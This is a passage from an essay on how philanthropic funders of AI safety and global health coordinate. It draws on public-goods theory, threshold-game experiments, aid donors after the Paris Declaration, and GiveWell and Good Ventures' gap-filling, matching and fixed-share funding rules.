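Free-riding of this kind seems most likely with money that its owners haven't yet assigned to a cause, such as much of the wealth from Anthropic's listing. A new donor who sees Coefficient Giving committing over $1 billion in a year might conclude that AI safety has enough and give to global health instead. If Coefficient's spending has greatly reduced how much good another dollar would do for safety, that choice is reasonable even for someone who cares only about doing the most good. It becomes a problem if the money would still do more good in safety and many donors who personally prefer other causes leave safety to the largest funder.

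### The wrong mix as well as too little

Cornes and Itaya (2004) extend the model to several goods in *Models with Two or More Public Goods*, later published as *On the Private Provision of Two or More Public Goods* (2010). They show that donors who give separately usually produce the wrong mix of public goods as well as too little in total. The mix is wrong in that the donors could all be better off if they moved some of their spending from one good to another, keeping the total the same, and compensated whoever lost.

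In one of their examples, with the sums scaled up and the goods renamed, Fund A has $60 million and Fund B has $30 million. Each cares about misalignment, misuse and a cause of its own, but A gives misalignment twice the weight of misuse and B does the reverse. In equilibrium A gives $40 million to misalignment, B gives $20 million to misuse, and neither funds the problem the other weights more.

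We can measure how much a fund values the last dollar spent on each route by how much money the fund would give up from its own cause to get that dollar. The last dollar on misuse is worth $1 to A and $1 to B. The last dollar on misalignment is worth $1 to A but only 25 cents to B. If a dollar moved from misalignment to misuse, A would lose almost nothing and B would gain 75 cents. But all the money on misalignment is A's, and A has no reason of its own to move it. If B paid A a little to move it, both would be better off.

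Neutrality also holds across routes if some funder connects them. Suppose a misalignment specialist and a misuse specialist work alongside a generalist that funds both routes. If somebody moves $1 million from the misalignment specialist's budget to the misuse specialist's, and each specialist changes its giving by that amount, the generalist moves $1 million of its own from misuse to misalignment, which returns both routes to their original funding. Cornes and Itaya prove this for chains of any length, as long as every funder in the chain keeps contributing to the goods that link it to its neighbours. A large generalist could therefore undo a donor's attempt to change the balance between routes by backing a specialist fund.

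### When one funded route is useless alone

A route can also go unfunded when no fund is trying to free-ride. Suppose blocking each of two routes to catastrophe takes $10 million, and any smaller amount achieves nothing. Funds A and B have $10 million each. If they block both routes, each fund scores 20. Blocking only one achieves nothing, because the catastrophe happens through the other. Each fund could instead spend its money on a cause of its own and score 6.

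If A expects B to stay out, A would score 0 by funding a route and 6 by staying out, so it stays out too. Neither fund contributing is therefore an equilibrium, even though both would much prefer the equilibrium where both contribute. The earlier proof that funders reach the pooled optimum doesn't apply, because it assumes that small changes in funding are useful and that funders have no other use for their money. If the funds had to spend their budgets on these two routes, neither would lose anything by funding first.

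Paying is worthwhile for A only if it thinks B is more than 30% likely to join. The required probability rises as more funders have to take part. If four others each had to cover a route and the scores stayed the same, each would have to be more than 74% likely to pay, assuming they decide independently. A single fund with $20 million could avoid this problem by covering both routes itself, since it would score 20 instead of the 12 it could get from its own cause. Small funders with the same total can't do that without some assurance that the others will pay.

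Announcing early helps A in this case but hurts it in the giver's dilemma. If A publicly commits $10 million to one of the two routes, B's best reply is to fund the other, and A's score rises from 6 to 20. If A makes the same announcement about a project that B would have funded alone, A's score falls from 16 to 10. The two situations can look alike from outside, because in both an important route has no money and neither funder has announced anything. Before announcing, a funder therefore has to work out whether the other is holding back in the hope of not having to pay, or because it will fund one route only if someone else funds the other.

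## Do people coordinate on complementary projects in experiments and in other fields?

Economists have run experiments on both free-riding, where people wait for somebody else to pay, and coordination failure, where people hold back for fear of paying alone. Most of the participants were students playing for small sums. Foreign aid is a much larger case, in which donor governments fund the same countries and sectors. In 2005 they promised to divide the work among themselves.

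### Weakest links in the laboratory

The laboratory version of the weakest-link case is the minimum-effort game, in which each player picks a number, say from 1 to 7, and everyone's earnings depend on the lowest number anyone picks. Suppose each player earns $2 times the lowest number in the group minus $1 times their own number. If all pick 7, each earns $7, and if all pick 1, each earns $1. As with the islanders' dykes, everyone picking the same number is an equilibrium, whichever number it is.

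Everyone does better if all players pick 7, but picking 7 is riskier, since a player who picks it loses $5 if anyone else picks 1. If the others will pick either 7 or 1, picking 7 has the higher expected payoff only when the chance that all of them pick 7 is above 50%. A single partner therefore has to be more than 50% likely to pick 7, while each of 11 partners who decide independently has to be more than 94% likely to.

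The best-known experiment on games of this kind is reported in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990). The players, who had to coordinate without talking, quickly settled on the least risky choice, although all of them would have earned more if everyone had chosen a higher one. *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results* (Crawford, 1991) attributes this to players being unsure what the others would do and adapting to what they saw from round to round.

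Gillet and Van Vugt report that pairs play efficiently, as Hirshleifer predicted for the islanders and their dykes, and that groups of three do fairly well but larger groups don't. In a 2007 review of the experiments, Devetag and Ortmann concluded that groups are more likely to reach a good outcome if they play many rounds with the same partners, learn the results after each round and can adjust their choices in small steps (cited in Corazzini, Cotton and Valbonesi, 2014, *Donor Coordination in Project Funding*).

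A dozen AI safety funders are a large group by these standards, but they have most of the conditions that help groups coordinate. They meet the same partners every year, can make grants of any size, and learn at least part of what the others did. They can also talk, which should be especially useful in a game like this because, unlike in the giver's dilemma, nobody gains by lying. A player who intends to pick 1 earns $1 whatever the others do, and so has no reason to trick them into picking 7.

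A bigger difference is that a funder can pay for any route, while each player in these games controls only one number. So the pessimistic result for large groups applies mainly where no single funder can afford to close the gap, such as when several routes each need a large sum before any of them is useful.

*An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) compares the weakest-link rule with its opposite, the best-shot rule, where only the largest contribution counts. For example, if several teams write a tool for the same security problem and everyone uses the best one, money for the others adds nothing. Theory predicts the least free-riding under the weakest-link rule and the most under the best-shot rule. The results strongly supported the theory when players moved one after another, but when everyone chose at once, players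 made only partial progress towards the predicted outcome. The experiments used pairs, so they are weak evidence about how a dozen funders would behave. They still suggest that funders could be more tempted to free-ride within a route, where several approaches may substitute for one another, than between routes.

### Several projects that each need a minimum

AI safety funders choose among many projects, and some projects are useless below a minimum scale. Corazzini, Cotton and Valbonesi put 240 people, mainly undergraduates at the University of Bologna, into groups of four that stayed together for 12 rounds. In each round, each player got 55 tokens and earned two points for each token they kept. If a project received at least 132 of the group's 220 tokens, every member earned one point for each token given to it, plus a bonus. Otherwise, the tokens given to it were lost.

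With one project and a bonus of 30 points, players who split the cost evenly each give 33 tokens and earn 206 points. If they all keep their tokens, each earns 110. The researchers then varied the number of projects and the differences between them, with 12 groups in each version.

| Projects on offer | Groups that funded a project in round 1 | Groups that did so, average of all rounds | Average gift (of 55 tokens) | Average earnings (points) |
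|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 75% | 80.6% | 37.4 | 189 |
| Four identical | 0% | 47.9% | 28.3 | 143 |
| Four, one with a higher bonus | 75% | 80.6% | 36.2 | 188 |
| Four identical, one suggested at random on screen | 58% | 63.2% | 30.2 | 166 |
| Four, one with a lower bonus | 0% | 37.5% | 27.2 | 130 |

Groups with four identical projects succeeded less often and gave less in total than groups with only one. If four people each give 33 tokens to a project picked at random from four, the chance that they all pick the same one is 1 in 64. Groups with four identical projects learned to coordinate, and by the middle four rounds they succeeded 60% of the time, but they had lost a lot of tokens by then. A third of the people in these groups earned less on average than if they had kept everything.

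Having one clearly better project removed the problem completely. A random suggestion helped in the first round, but its effect over the whole experiment was too uncertain to rule out either no help or full success. The most interesting result for funders is in the last row of the table, where the project that stood out had the usual bonus of 30 points and the other three had 40. Players ignored the project that was easy to agree on, spread their tokens over the three with higher bonuses, and ended up with far less than players who had only the 30-point project to fund. The researchers suggest that people look at what a project would pay if it succeeded and neglect the chance that others won't join them.

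Professional funders can avoid much of this problem by emailing each other. The students could not tell each other which project to choose, and they struggled mostly because they had to pick the same label from several identical ones. Real projects also differ, which can help funders settle on the same one, although they may disagree about which is better. The problem still applies when several promising organizations each need a few large grants to get started and every funder backs its own favourite. This can cause real losses even if all of the organizations are good.

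The thresholds seem to be essential to the result. Corazzini and colleagues cite an experiment by Bernasconi and others in which there was no threshold and people gave more when one public good was split into two identical parts. In another, Scheibehenne and colleagues let people keep a euro or give it to a charity on a list, and the length of the list made no significant difference to giving. So a longer list of AI safety organizations shouldn't reduce total giving merely by being long, as long as most of them can use small grants. (The failure rates on crowdfunding sites, which Corazzini and colleagues put at about 56% on Kickstarter and 8% on the lending site Kiva, don't settle the matter, because outsiders can't tell how many of the failed projects deserved money.)

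In the versions described so far, a group could afford at most one project. The researchers also tested 48 people who each had 220 tokens, so that one person could pay for a project alone and a group could fund all four with 60% of its tokens, the same share that one project took before. Groups funded at least one project 77.1% of the time, but all four only 24.3% of the time.

This version is closer to AI safety, where the largest funders can pay for most projects themselves. Players ran little risk of wasting a gift, but free-riding became the problem instead. A player who paid 132 tokens to fund a project alone gave up 264 points and got back 162, although the four players together received 648. On average, players gave 44% of their tokens, compared with 68% when there was one project to fund and little money to spare.

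These players could keep the money they didn't contribute. Funders can't, though giving it to a cause that other funders value less has a similar effect. The experiment also leaves out complementarity. The points from the four projects were added together, so a group that had paid for three of them gained no more from the fourth than from the first. If each project had blocked a different route to catastrophe, leaving one out could have wasted much of the money spent on the rest. Theory predicts that this would make people more willing to fund all four, but these experiments can't show whether it does.

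### Letting somebody else choose

Donors who can't agree on a project can hand their money to an intermediary. Corazzini, Cotton and Reggiani (2019), in *Delegation and Coordination with Multiple Threshold Public Goods*, tested this with 432 people at Bocconi University in Milan. Half of them faced 12 projects at once and the other half faced one. The 12 projects had the same thresholds as before. Four paid a bonus of 30 points and eight paid 20, and the computer reshuffled the bonuses among the projects after every fourth round.

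Some groups had no intermediary. In others, the computer picked one of the four players as the intermediary each round, and the other three could transfer tokens to that player before anyone gave to a project. Some intermediaries could keep the transfers, while others had to pass on everything they received to a project.

Groups without an intermediary reached a threshold in 39.4% of rounds, groups with an unrestricted one in 29.6%, and groups whose intermediary had to pass the money on in 66.2%. The last rate is significantly higher than the other two, which do not differ significantly from each other. Players with a restricted intermediary gave more than players without one (30 tokens rather than 24), but that difference could be due to chance. Their groups reached a threshold more often largely because their tokens went to the same place.

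The intermediary's advantage was greatest when the best projects had just changed. Without an intermediary, no group succeeded in round 1 or round 5, and only one of 18 did in round 9. With a restricted intermediary, half the groups succeeded in round 1 and two-thirds did in rounds 5 and 9. AI safety funders may face a similar problem whenever a new route becomes urgent, because they don't yet have a shared habit of who pays for what.

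Trust explains much of the gap between the two kinds of intermediary. In Corazzini and colleagues' experiment, the three other players could together hand over up to 165 tokens. If the intermediary could keep the money, they handed over about 76 tokens in round 1 and 21 in round 12. If it couldn't, they handed over 84 at the start and 71 at the end. On average, unrestricted intermediaries put slightly more into projects than they had received, but that figure includes their own tokens, and restricted intermediaries added about 25 tokens of their own.

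The experiment put unrestricted intermediaries at a disadvantage, since the computer chose a new one in each round and nobody could earn the job by doing it well. Corazzini and colleagues describe an experiment by Hamman, Weber and Woon in which groups elected a delegate who then set everyone's contribution for three rounds, and contributions rose close to the best level for the group. Managers of a real fund also need their donors to come back, and donors can usually read about past grants. I expect a rule about where money may go to matter most for a new fund with no record. In philanthropy, theft is also a smaller worry than a manager who in good faith prefers a different route from the donor's, and a rule that only bars the manager from keeping the money doesn't stop them from choosing that route.

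Donors may also follow the richest member of their group. In *Coordinated selection of collective action*, Corazzini, Cotton and colleagues (2024) study groups whose members want to work on one joint project but may disagree about which is best. In a related working paper, *Pro-Rich and Progressive*, Corazzini, Cotton and colleagues find that groups tend to choose the option their wealthiest member prefers, and to fund it successfully. This helps funders agree when a project needs several of them, but it can do harm when routes are complementary. If Coefficient Giving has already covered its preferred route, smaller funders who follow it add little and would do more good on a route it has not funded.

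### Foreign aid after the Paris Declaration

Aid donors resemble AI safety funders more closely than students in experiments do. They are professionals who talk to each other constantly and choose how much to give, and most can pay for work in almost any country or sector. The needs they fund are also partly complementary, since a clinic does more good if a road leads to it.

In the Paris Declaration of March 2005, donors promised to make aid more effective, partly by "eliminating duplication of efforts" and using their comparative advantages. A donor with good health experts, for example, might concentrate on health and leave schools to others. Part of the reason was the administrative burden on recipients, since a ministry that deals with 15 donors has to write reports for all of them. Knack and Rahman had already found that scattered aid weakens the bureaucracy in aid-dependent countries.

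*Donor Coordination and Specialization* (Nunnenkamp, Öhler and Thiele 2011) tests whether donors kept the promise, using the aid commitments of 19 donors to about 140 countries in 24 sectors from 1998 to 2009. It measures specialization with the Theil index, which is zero if a donor gives everything to one sector in one country and rises as the donor spreads its money. To measure the overlap between two donors, it compares the share of its budget that each gives to every combination of country and sector, and adds up the smaller shares. The overlap is 1 if their portfolios are identical and 0 if they have nothing in common.

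The researchers compared each year with 2004, allowing for lasting differences between donors and for changes in the size and type of aid. Donors were no more specialized in any year after the declaration than before it. Overlap was higher in every year from 2005 to 2009, although the 2007 rise was not statistically significant in one version of the analysis. The results were much the same when they used only the data since 2004. Some kinds of aid became less scattered, but this came from donors shifting toward debt relief and payments straight into governments' budgets. Nunnenkamp and Thiele later worked with Albena Sotirova to study where projects were located within Malawi. They found no compelling evidence of more specialization there either, and the division of labour between districts may have got worse.

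This shows that the promise did not produce the behaviour it described, but it may still have slowed the growth in overlap. All 19 donors had signed it, so there was no comparison group.

Overlap is also a poor measure of whether money goes where it is needed. In the earlier example with three equally costly routes, Fund A had $60 million and Fund B had $40 million. If both spread their money evenly, their overlap is 1. If A pays for misalignment and misuse and B mostly for competition, it is 0.17. Every route gets $33.3 million either way, but the second plan avoids having two sets of grantmakers learn about all three routes. An overlap of 1 can mean duplication or two funders who independently found the right balance. Nunnenkamp and colleagues also point out that donors who pay into a common fund run by one of them will look as if they overlap. They cite evidence that donors had been slow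 to set up such arrangements, so this probably doesn't explain the whole rise in overlap.

A more direct test is whether donors give less where others have given more, as they would if they were filling gaps. The evidence that Nunnenkamp and colleagues review is mixed. Davies and Klasen found that aid from other donors tends to attract more, although the effect weakened somewhat in later years, and Frot and Santiso found signs of herding. Berthélemy first found the same effect as Davies and Klasen, but it reversed when he controlled for fixed differences in his data. Donors can also arrive together because they all react to the same news, such as a less corrupt new government.

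### Why the donors did not divide the work

One explanation is that governments want their aid to be visible. The World Bank has described donors as wanting to plant their flags almost everywhere, and the economist William Easterly has criticized their habit of giving to all sectors in all countries. A government that values its own presence in a country will stay there when others arrive. It is therefore less likely to free-ride, like Andreoni's donors who enjoy giving for its own sake, but more likely to duplicate other donors' work.

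Donors may also overlap because they want political influence, which could make a powerful country less willing to leave a region to another donor. Nunnenkamp and colleagues found some support for this, since donors spread their aid more widely while they sat on the UN Security Council. But donors with larger economies or stronger trade interests in developing countries overlapped less, though we would expect the opposite if donors were seeking influence, so this is at best part of the explanation.

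The promise was also hard to enforce. According to Nunnenkamp and colleagues, the official surveys that monitored the Paris Declaration never defined indicators for specialization or the division of labour. A donor could therefore agree that someone should leave a crowded sector without anyone measuring whether that donor had left.

Unlike government aid donors, AI safety funders don't have to impress voters or promote exports, and there are fewer of them, so they should find it easier to leave a route to someone else. Still, foundations also care about their reputations, and their staff get attached to the fields they know. A funder that leaves a route also loses the contacts and expertise it would need to judge whether the others are covering it well. So the aid record gives reason to doubt that regular conversation and a general promise to specialize will be enough. If AI safety funders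 made such a promise, they would at least need to publish how much each of them spends on each route, so that the others could check whether it was being kept.

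## Should a large funder fill gaps, match smaller donors or pay a fixed share?

Two funders of similar size can agree on a split, but a dominant funder can't negotiate one with thousands of small donors. GiveWell and Good Ventures worked through this problem publicly between 2013 and 2016. GiveWell publishes a short list of top charities, mostly in global health, and individuals give to them on its advice. It was also advising Good Ventures, partly through the Open Philanthropy Project, which later became Coefficient Giving. The same people were therefore advising both the large donor and the small ones on the same charities.

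### Giving first

In 2013 Good Ventures considered waiting until after the December giving season and then topping up each charity to GiveWell's minimum target. If a deworming charity raised $1.2 million of its $2 million target, for example, Good Ventures would add the other $800,000. But then anyone who gave that charity $1,000 would just save Good Ventures $1,000. *Our Giving Season Plans* (2013) explains that Good Ventures announced its grants in advance for this reason. The grants covered about 75% of the minimum targets, and Good Ventures promised not to top up the charities later.

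A funder that announces its grant first can't cut it when others give, but it also can't fill the gaps they leave. If the funder bases its grant on a forecast of small donors' gifts, those donors are only partly protected from having their gifts reduce the grant. In 2014 Good Ventures again announced its grants before the giving season, and GiveWell considered its own forecast of individual giving when it recommended the amounts. The gifts GiveWell expected had already lowered Good Ventures' grants, so only unexpected gifts added their full value.

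GiveWell also decided against frequent updates on how much each charity had raised, because donors would then hold back to see what others gave. It planned to post a notice only when a charity was sure to raise as much as it could use well.

The donor who told GiveWell about a planned $1 million gift to the worm-treatment charity SCI disagreed with GiveWell about SCI's ceiling, the most it should raise. GiveWell compromised by setting a target of $6.8 million, $500,000 above its own ceiling, so the donation raised SCI's total by only half the gift's value. GiveWell wanted to avoid punishing donors for sharing their plans, but the compromise only halved the penalty, since SCI would have received $500,000 more if the donor had kept quiet. Secrecy doesn't work for long, though, because GiveWell counts everything a charity has received when it sets later targets.

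Two weeks later GiveWell offered similar terms to anyone who disagreed with its ceilings. It would raise a charity's ceiling by half of that donor's gift when allocating the money that other people had left to its judgement. One reader objected that GiveWell would then be sending money to charities it thought had enough. But the rule depends on the size of the gift, so donors gain nothing by exaggerating how much a charity could use. David Barry, a commenter, had calculated the effect of instead averaging GiveWell's ceiling and the donor's, weighting each by the money behind it. A donor who claimed that SCI could use $25 million would then have raised its ceiling by $4.35 million with a $1 million gift.

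### Three rules for a dominant funder

By late 2015, GiveWell's top charities could use far more money than their donors were likely to give. *Good Ventures and giving now vs. later* (GiveWell, 2015) compares three rules that Good Ventures could follow. It could wait and fill whatever gaps remained, which GiveWell called funging; match individuals' donations dollar for dollar; or split, committing in advance to a fixed share of each gap. The table shows what each rule does for a project that needs $10 million, if the fixed share is half.

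| Large funder's rule | Project's total if small donors give $2 million | If they give $3 million | If they give $6 million | What a small donor's extra dollar adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fill the gap | $10 million | $10 million | $10 million | nothing |
| Match | $4 million | $6 million | $12 million | $2 |
| Pay half | $7 million | $8 million | $11 million | $1 |

If a large funder always fills the gap, the project gets what it needs, but small donors can increase its funding only by giving after the large funder has finished or by hiding their gifts. GiveWell expected that many would eventually stop giving to the top charities. Those who kept giving without noticing the problem would in effect be funding the rest of Good Ventures' portfolio, which included grants many of them disliked.

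Matching rewards small donors for reporting their gifts, but it lets them decide how much the large funder gives and to whom. If they favour a charity that already has enough, a one-to-one match doubles the waste.

Good Ventures had tried this in 2013, offering up to $5 million to match gifts to GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to very poor households. The match was real, because Good Ventures would have kept any part that donors didn't claim. According to GiveWell's *Good Ventures matching gift to GiveDirectly and grants to top charities*, Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld advised against it because they thought the money would do more good later, while their colleague Alexander Berger supported it. GiveDirectly's *Good Ventures matching challenge* (2014) reports that more than 4,000 people gave $5,019,543. That was slightly over the limit, so if any one donor of less than about $19,500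 had given nothing, Good Ventures would still have paid the full $5 million. The match may have brought in many new donors, but in hindsight few of their individual gifts increased what Good Ventures paid.

Splitting gives donors no reason to hide their plans, as long as the large funder doesn't base its share on a prediction of what they will give. GiveWell chose splitting for 2015 and calculated Good Ventures' total in three steps.

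1. Add up the gaps that somebody had to fill, such as money that would let a charity start work in a new country. These came to $24.9 million, and Good Ventures would pay all of it.
2. Add up all the gaps that were clearly better than giving cash to the very poor and that would also suit individual donors. These came to about $89 million, and half of that is $44.4 million.
3. Recommend the larger of the two figures, $44.4 million.

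GiveWell chose 50% largely to avoid basing the figure on a forecast of individual giving. The rule fixed only the total, and Good Ventures then paid for the most valuable gaps first. GiveWell's *Our updated top charities for giving season 2015* (2015) reports that the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for bednets, would probably still need another $27.5 million in the coming year. GiveWell expected other donors to give about $15 million to all its charities by the end of January. Even if all of that went to bednets, the foundation would be $12.5 million short. GiveWell accepted this because it thought that a funder who filled every gap would drive other donors away and raise less money in the long run.

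GiveWell's *A conversation with Professor S. Nageeb Ali, May 9, 2016* (2016) records a discussion of the three rules between Karnofsky and Ali, an economist at Pennsylvania State University. Ali hadn't come across splitting before but thought it defensible. It doesn't require talking to every donor, and because the large funder moves first, everyone else has a definite sum to raise. He agreed that filling gaps would put donors off, though he thought they might take a couple of years to notice. He wrote that he knew of no theoretical work on this kind of coordination, so this is an expert's opinion rather than an established result.

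The notes also describe a compromise in which the large funder pays half, waits for others to give, and then fills half of what is left. In the $10 million example, if small donors give $2 million, the large funder gives $5 million and then $1.5 million, for a total of $8.5 million. Each extra dollar from a small donor adds 50 cents to that total. Alternatively, the large funder could pay half and promise to bring every project up to 80% of its target. An extra dollar from a small donor would then add nothing until small donors had given $3 million in total, and a full dollar after that.

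### What happens when the gap comes back next year

Carl Shulman, who did some consulting for GiveWell on the Open Philanthropy Project, argued on his blog Reflective Disequilibrium in 2016 that splitting a funding gap works as GiveWell described only if it happens once. Suppose a charity has a $1 billion gap on 1 December and a large donor fills half of whatever remains each day. By the end of the month, the donor has filled all but about 50 cents. A small donor who gives with ten days left raises the charity's final total by only about a thousandth of their gift, because the large donor would have covered nearly all of it anyway.

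A fixed share also turns into gap-filling, though more slowly, if the large donor recalculates its contribution each year. If unfilled gaps carry over completely, a small donor's $100 adds $50 after one further round, $25 after two and $12.50 after three.

How much of a gift survives depends on how quickly needs disappear if nobody meets them. Suppose a fraction d of the unfilled gap vanishes each year because the opportunity has passed. If the large donor pays half of the remainder every year, the fraction of a small gift that permanently adds to what gets funded is:

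d / (1 − (1 − d)/2) = 2d / (1 + d)

That is $18.18 for every $100 if 10% of the gap vanishes each year, $40 if 25% does, and $66.67 if 50% does. An AI safety grant that lets a researcher accept a job this month or pays for work on a bill before a vote therefore keeps much more of its value under splitting than a grant towards a building that the large funder could pay for next year. One reader added that early money may help a young organization grow faster, which would give it a bigger gap later, so an early gift could attract more from the large funder.

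GiveWell had recognized a milder form of the problem in 2014, when it conceded that a gift might lower Good Ventures' grant the next year but called the link very indirect and rough. When a reader asked about this in 2015, Karnofsky answered that a donated dollar would have a dollar's worth of impact "this year". Shulman objected to the same post's stronger claim that splitting avoided "any reality or appearance" of funging. He suggested that the large donor could pay half of only the new gap each year, or subtract past unmet gaps before calculating its share. Either method would better keep the promise to small donors but give the large donor less control over how much each charity received.

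He also doubted that small donors lose much when this happens. He thought the money Good Ventures saved had a good chance of doing more good than bednets, since it might go to science, politics or protecting future generations. A donor who agrees has little reason to mind being offset.

### Are the other donors allies?

Benjamin Ross Hoffman, in *GiveWell*, a series of blog posts on Good Ventures' funding of the top charities, objects to the argument for splitting. As he reconstructs it, Good Ventures would lose its bargaining power if it promised to fill every gap. Other donors would move to their own second choices, Good Ventures would use up its money on bednets, and the causes only Good Ventures understood would go unfunded. He grants this could happen, but says nobody had checked whether donors would really leave, which GiveWell could have done by asking them. He argues that in a repeated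 game it makes sense to start by cooperating and become tougher only if others take advantage.

But GiveWell's worry applies even if donors are perfectly cooperative, because a person who learns that Good Ventures will fund the bednets regardless can do more good by giving to something else. When a commenter suggested testing the rules by changing them from year to year, Karnofsky replied that his concern was about the long term, so one or two years of data wouldn't settle it. That may be right, but it also means GiveWell had no evidence of how many donors would leave.

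Hoffman also argued that 50% was too low to be a fair share for such a large donor. The fortune behind Good Ventures was about $10 billion, and giving away 5% of it a year would come to $500 million. About $50 million for the top charities is a tenth of that. By the same standard, a person who gives $8,000 a year would owe the top charities only $800, and Hoffman guessed that most GiveWell donors gave more. He then compared the $500 million with the roughly $40 million that other donors gave through GiveWell in 2015, which would make Good Ventures' share about 93%. This comparison favours his conclusion because it counts everything Good Ventures might give to any cause, but only what the other donors gave to GiveWell's charities. He acknowledged that a survey of donors' total charity budgets would be a better basis.

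Hoffman recommended in *GiveWell and the problem of partial funding* that Good Ventures either fund the top charities fully or phase out its support. He thought paying half misled donors into thinking that the charities were among the best uses of Good Ventures' money and that it couldn't afford to fund them fully. But a funder can believe a charity is excellent, have the money to fund it, and still want others to contribute, and GiveWell publicly explained that this was its position.

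His more practical complaint was that a dominant funder discourages others from looking for good projects. He knew of several people who had been reluctant to investigate an opportunity because they feared getting in the Open Philanthropy Project's way. He asked it to publish lists of its planned, current and abandoned investigations. Such lists would help whichever rule the funder followed, and they cost much less than a grant.

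### Why Good Ventures dropped the fixed share

Good Ventures abandoned the 2015 rule after one year. Karnofsky (2016), in *Good Ventures and Giving Now vs. Later (2016 Update)*, explains that this was mainly because he had become more optimistic about what its money could do if it waited, rather than because of the objections to splitting. He imagined four much better uses that might emerge for billions of dollars, including work on risks from advanced AI. If each had an independent 10% chance of being five times as good as the top charities, there would be a 34% chance that at least one was. Saved money would then be worth, on average, at least 1.7 times as much as a gift to the top charities (34% × 5), even if it were worth nothing otherwise.

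Taken alone, that was a reason to cut the grants sharply. But Karnofsky considered his estimate very unstable and didn't want charities and other donors to suffer each time he changed his mind. He recommended $50 million, close to the level at the end of the previous year. From then on, Good Ventures set a budget for the top charities according to its overall priorities, whatever the size of their gaps. Karnofsky still favoured splitting as the default for the hardest coordination problems. He had spent nearly all his time on the top-charity question thinking about coordination, and wished he had spent more of it on the value of saved money.

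A budget fixed in advance also protects small donors, as a reader pointed out in a comment on the 2015 post. If Good Ventures will give $50 million to the top charities in any case, a gift to one of them may lead Good Ventures to move money to another, but the group still gains the full gift. The donor loses some control over which charity benefits, but the money no longer goes to unrelated causes. This holds only if the gift doesn't affect next year's budget.

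### A billion dollars for GiveWell's recommendations

A dominant funder's plans can change a lot. In July 2026 Coefficient Giving raised its commitment to GiveWell's recommendations for the year from $175 million to $1 billion. When Coefficient made an earlier commitment in 2023, GiveWell did not expect its support to last beyond 2025.

Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) describes the increase as a one-off. Coefficient Giving expects Good Ventures and others to give much more to global health in future, and wants to fund good projects now and help charities grow before that money arrives. It warns that the forecast depends on the value of very volatile assets, so the money may never come.

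In global health, Coefficient tries to equalize marginal value rather than follow any of the three rules. It moves money until the last dollar does as much good through GiveWell as through its own grants. It halved the minimum return it requires of those grants, to a level it puts at roughly 4.5 times GiveWell's benchmark. GiveWell lowered its own minimum from 8 to 6 times the benchmark earlier in the year. If GiveWell's minimum stays higher, Coefficient says it will consider raising its own or sending GiveWell more money.

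When a large funder equalizes marginal returns across its grants, it can cancel out another donor's choice between them. Suppose Coefficient divides a fixed total between GiveWell and its other global health programmes, and GiveWell can absorb four times as much as the other programmes before its returns fall by the same amount. If an outside donor gives $100 million to GiveWell, Coefficient moves $20 million of its own money to the other programmes, and GiveWell gains $80 million. If the donor gives the $100 million to the other programmes instead, Coefficient moves $80 million to GiveWell, and the result is the same. This fits Coefficient's advice that the news shouldn't affect a donor's choice between GiveWell and its other global health work.

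The fall in GiveWell's minimum can reasonably affect a donor's choice between GiveWell and everything else. Someone who knows of a project worth 7 times GiveWell's benchmark should have preferred GiveWell when its minimum was 8 and should prefer the project now that the minimum is 6. Coefficient calls some movement of this kind "perfectly rational" but thinks donors could easily overdo it. GiveWell still wants their money, and promises in *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) to tell them if it reaches a funding level where other options are better.

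Large donors have a stronger case for looking elsewhere. Coefficient Giving's commitment is about as big as everything GiveWell expected to grant in 2026, so GiveWell might not grant another $50 million until 2027 unless it finds more to fund. But GiveWell has doubled its research staff in two years, from 38 to 79, and had committed over $400 million by July, nearly as much as in all of 2025, so it may be able to grant more than it forecast. A donor who doubts this could fund what later grants will depend on, such as new organizations and people to run them. Coefficient Giving is trying to do the same with its Launchpad Funds, which will seed new funds for neglected problems in global health.

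Some people objected that the money should have gone to other causes. Eric Dalva, on the Effective Altruism Forum, thought the decision was bad under a wide range of views about AI and biosecurity, though he was much less opposed if the grant didn't reduce spending on them. Coefficient Giving says it is still rapidly expanding its AI work. In the same year it co-funded its largest grant, $276 million for Against Malaria Foundation bednets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. It says $212 million of that came from Good Ventures, which in 2015 left a $27.5 million gap at the same charity for others to fill.

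### Which rule suits complementary routes?

GiveWell's top charities are close to independent. A bednet protects a child whether or not another charity has treated that child for worms, so if a bednet gap goes unfilled, only the value of the bednets is lost. When routes are complementary, an unfilled gap in one also lowers the value of the money already spent on the others.

Suppose three routes cost the same to guard. A large funder has $240 million for them, and small donors give their entire $60 million to misalignment. If all the money were pooled, the best split would be $100 million for each route. The table shows overall safety S under each rule, using the CES formula with equal weights.

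| Large funder's rule | Totals for misalignment, misuse and competition ($ million) | S if ρ = 0 | S if ρ = −1 | S in the weakest-link case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fill gaps after small donors give | 100, 100, 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Pay 80% of every route | 140, 80, 80 | 96 | 93 | 80 |
| Fill gaps, but all small donors leave | 80, 80, 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Match dollar for dollar | 120, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

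Matching does worst because it repeats the small donors' misallocation. Splitting loses little at ρ = 0, but in the weakest-link case it loses as much as if every small donor had left. Splitting would also reach the optimum if the small donors spread their money evenly, so how well it does depends on whether they give where the gaps are.

Complementarity also changes the incentive that worried GiveWell, because a small donor who wants all three routes covered is better off when the large funder offsets the gift. If the large funder fills gaps from a fixed safety budget, a small donor's extra dollar for misalignment lets the funder move money to the other routes, and each of the three ends up with 33 cents more. With fixed shares, the dollar stays on misalignment, and in the weakest-link case it achieves nothing.

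This depends on the large funder promising its total for AI safety in advance. If it can spend what it saves on global health, or keep it for ten years, small donors have the same reason to leave that GiveWell identified in 2015. The funder also has to learn what they have given. If they put more than $120 million into misalignment, it can't restore the balance, because its $240 million can bring the other two routes only to $120 million each. It also can't always wait for them to give. A neglected route may need money immediately to hire people, and the funder should pay for that without waiting, as Good Ventures did with the gaps that somebody had to fill.

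Filling gaps works less well when donors disagree about the routes, because the large funder then offsets the small donors' choices, even when they know something it doesn't. Paying a fixed share for each route would let the small donors' judgement affect how much each route receives in total.

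## What happens when a funder limits its share of an organization's budget?

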